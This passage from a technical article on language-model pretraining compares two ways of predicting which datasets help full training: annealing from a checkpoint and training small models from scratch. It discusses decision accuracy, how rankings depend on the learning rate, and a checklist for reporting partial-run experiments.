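The signs agree again. The two errors are nearly equal, so they mostly cancel in the ranking, but with this much noise that could be a coincidence. The FineWeb2-DE model may also not be a matched control. The branches started at step 5,100 of its training, but their length and learning rate are unclear from the description.

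A separate experiment in *KletterMix* suggests that the benefit from the data itself isn't just noise. It annealed a 7B Olmo 3 checkpoint on 12B tokens, replacing 0% to 20% of the English mixture with the best-rated KletterMix documents.

| Share of KletterMix | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German average | 45.4 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| English average | 66.3 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

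Each mixture had a single run, and the German averages have standard errors of about 1.4 points. But if the share made no difference, the five results would come out in this order only once in 120 times. Varying the share is a good use of five branches, because each branch tests the effect and is also a rough repeat of its neighbours. There are no from-scratch runs at 7B to compare the branches with.

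So the best available case has two datasets, one starting checkpoint and one run per condition. No published study seems to have tested a large set of data changes both by annealing and by full training, so any general accuracy figure for annealing tests is a guess. Hägele and colleagues used their 24 pairs of runs to compare learning-rate schedules on unchanged data, and Tice and colleagues tested few data changes.

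### How well small models trained from scratch do

The older shortcut, training small models from scratch, has been tested much more thoroughly. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with 100 tokens per parameter. The datasets included popular web collections, versions with stricter or looser filters, and mixtures with some sources removed. They treated the ranking from the largest models, averaged over three seeds, as correct, and measured how often the results from a smaller size ranked a pair of datasets in the same order.

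Their measure is decision accuracy. Let $y_A$ be the score of the 1B model on dataset A, $\hat y_A$ the score that the small experiment predicts, and $\mathcal P$ the set of all pairs. Then

$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal P}\mathbb 1\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big].$$

This is the share of pairs in the right order, as in the invented example, and guessing gives 50%. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150M-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Training each of these models takes roughly 2% of the compute of a 1B run. About 60 of the 300 pairs were still in the wrong order. Some of those may not be real errors, because with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even the average of three 1B runs is uncertain.

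Several of their findings also apply to comparing branches. The compute needed to predict the ranking of datasets varied enormously by benchmark. On ARC-Easy, results from a small model could predict it with 100,000 times less compute than the large model used, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions from even much larger models were little better than chance. None of the eight variants of fitting curves across several model sizes was more efficient than ranking the datasets at one size. Comparing partly trained models worked as well as comparing finished ones that had used the same compute, presumably because every dataset was at the same point in the same schedule.

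At small sizes, the probability a model gives to the correct answer was often a better guide to larger models' accuracy than the small model's own accuracy. Using this measure raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from about chance to 80%. It did not help on maths benchmarks, where predictions from small models stayed close to chance. The OLMo 2 microanneals suggest that annealing has its clearest advantage on maths.

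We don't yet know which shortcut is more accurate, because nobody has measured annealing's decision accuracy to compare with the 80%. Measuring it would be fairly cheap. Magnusson and colleagues are releasing their models and datasets, so the from-scratch runs already exist. A researcher could take one 1B checkpoint from partway through training, anneal it for 10B tokens on each of the 25 datasets, and count how many pairs of datasets rank in the same order as they do with the complete 1B models. At the speed used above, this would take about 3,400 H100 hours, or $6,900, compared with around 820,000 H100 hours for the complete set of models.

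Small models and anneals also make different mistakes, so if the same dataset does better in both, the result is more convincing than agreement between two tests of the same kind. If they disagree, a team choosing data for most of pretraining has some reason to go with the small-model result, and a team choosing data for midtraining should go with the anneal.

### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

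The 80% figure has a weakness that also affects annealing. At each model size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* argues that this makes the comparison unfair, because the best settings depend on the data. The paper reports that minor changes to a small model's settings can reverse which dataset looks better. Developers tune the settings of a full-scale run to the data they have chosen, so the useful comparison is between datasets that each have their own best settings.

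Tuning every small run would defeat the purpose of a test meant to save compute. The paper instead proposes training the small models with a lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking correlated strongly with the ranking from larger, fully tuned models. The paper also proves that the method preserves the order of the datasets by their best achievable loss, but only for random-feature models, which are much simpler models in which training adjusts only the last layer.

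A rough calculation suggests why a lower rate might help. Suppose the model takes one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on dataset $D$, whose gradient is $g_D$. The loss $L$ on the test text then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L^{\top}g_D+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_D^{\top}H\,g_D,$$

where $H$ again describes the curvature of the loss. The first term is the improvement, which is large when training on $D$ moves the weights in a direction that also helps on the test text. The second is the cost of overshooting. It depends on how large and noisy the dataset's gradients are, and a developer could reduce it by tuning. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter, so at a low rate the comparison depends mainly on how useful the data are.

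This remedy doesn't carry over simply to annealing. A branch that starts at a very low learning rate may hardly change the model, as the Llama 3 405B anneal probably shows, and the differences between datasets would then be too small to distinguish from noise. A branch imitating a real midtraining stage also needs that stage's learning rate. A team can repeat the comparison between its two best datasets at half and at twice the starting rate, each time with a matching control. If the winner changes, the team should tune the rate for each dataset separately before choosing, just as it would recheck a close ranking at a second length.

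### A checklist for reporting or reviewing a partial run

A report on a partial-run experiment should answer the following questions, and a reviewer can ask for whichever answers are missing.

- What is the claim about: the effect of adding data late, the ranking of several datasets, or the effect of a change throughout training?
- Where did the branches start? Give the model size, the tokens seen so far, the learning rate as a share of its peak, and whether the checkpoint had already cooled down. Say whether the branches loaded the optimizer state.
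- What had the trunk already seen? Estimate how much of the new data, or of very similar data, was in it. For a removal experiment, give the share of the unwanted data that came before the branch point.
- What did each branch train on? Give the total tokens, the share of new data, the number of distinct new tokens and how often they repeated, the source of the replay data, and the full learning-rate schedule.
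- Was there a control branch with the same length, schedule, replay data, optimizer reset and post-training?
- How many trunks and how many repeats were there, and what differed between repeats? Say whether each standard error covers the choice of test questions, the variation between branches or the variation between trunks.
- How many candidates did the team try, including those it doesn't report? If it chose the best of them, did it run the winner again with a new seed?
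- Which checkpoint produced each score? If a score is an average over checkpoints, both branches need the same window, and the report should say whether it includes the cooldown.
- Did the team choose its benchmarks and its threshold for success before seeing the results, and did it check the new data for test questions?
- Does the result hold at a second length, a second learning rate or a second branch point? One such check on the leading candidates is worth more than another weak candidate.
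- Has the team compared any branch with a from-scratch run? If so, give the number of changes, the sign agreement, the rank correlation and the slope, along with the model size. If not, the report should say so next to any claim about full training.
- Can someone else repeat the analysis? The starting checkpoint, the data order and the answers to individual questions are enough to recalculate the errors, and they let other teams add branches of their own.
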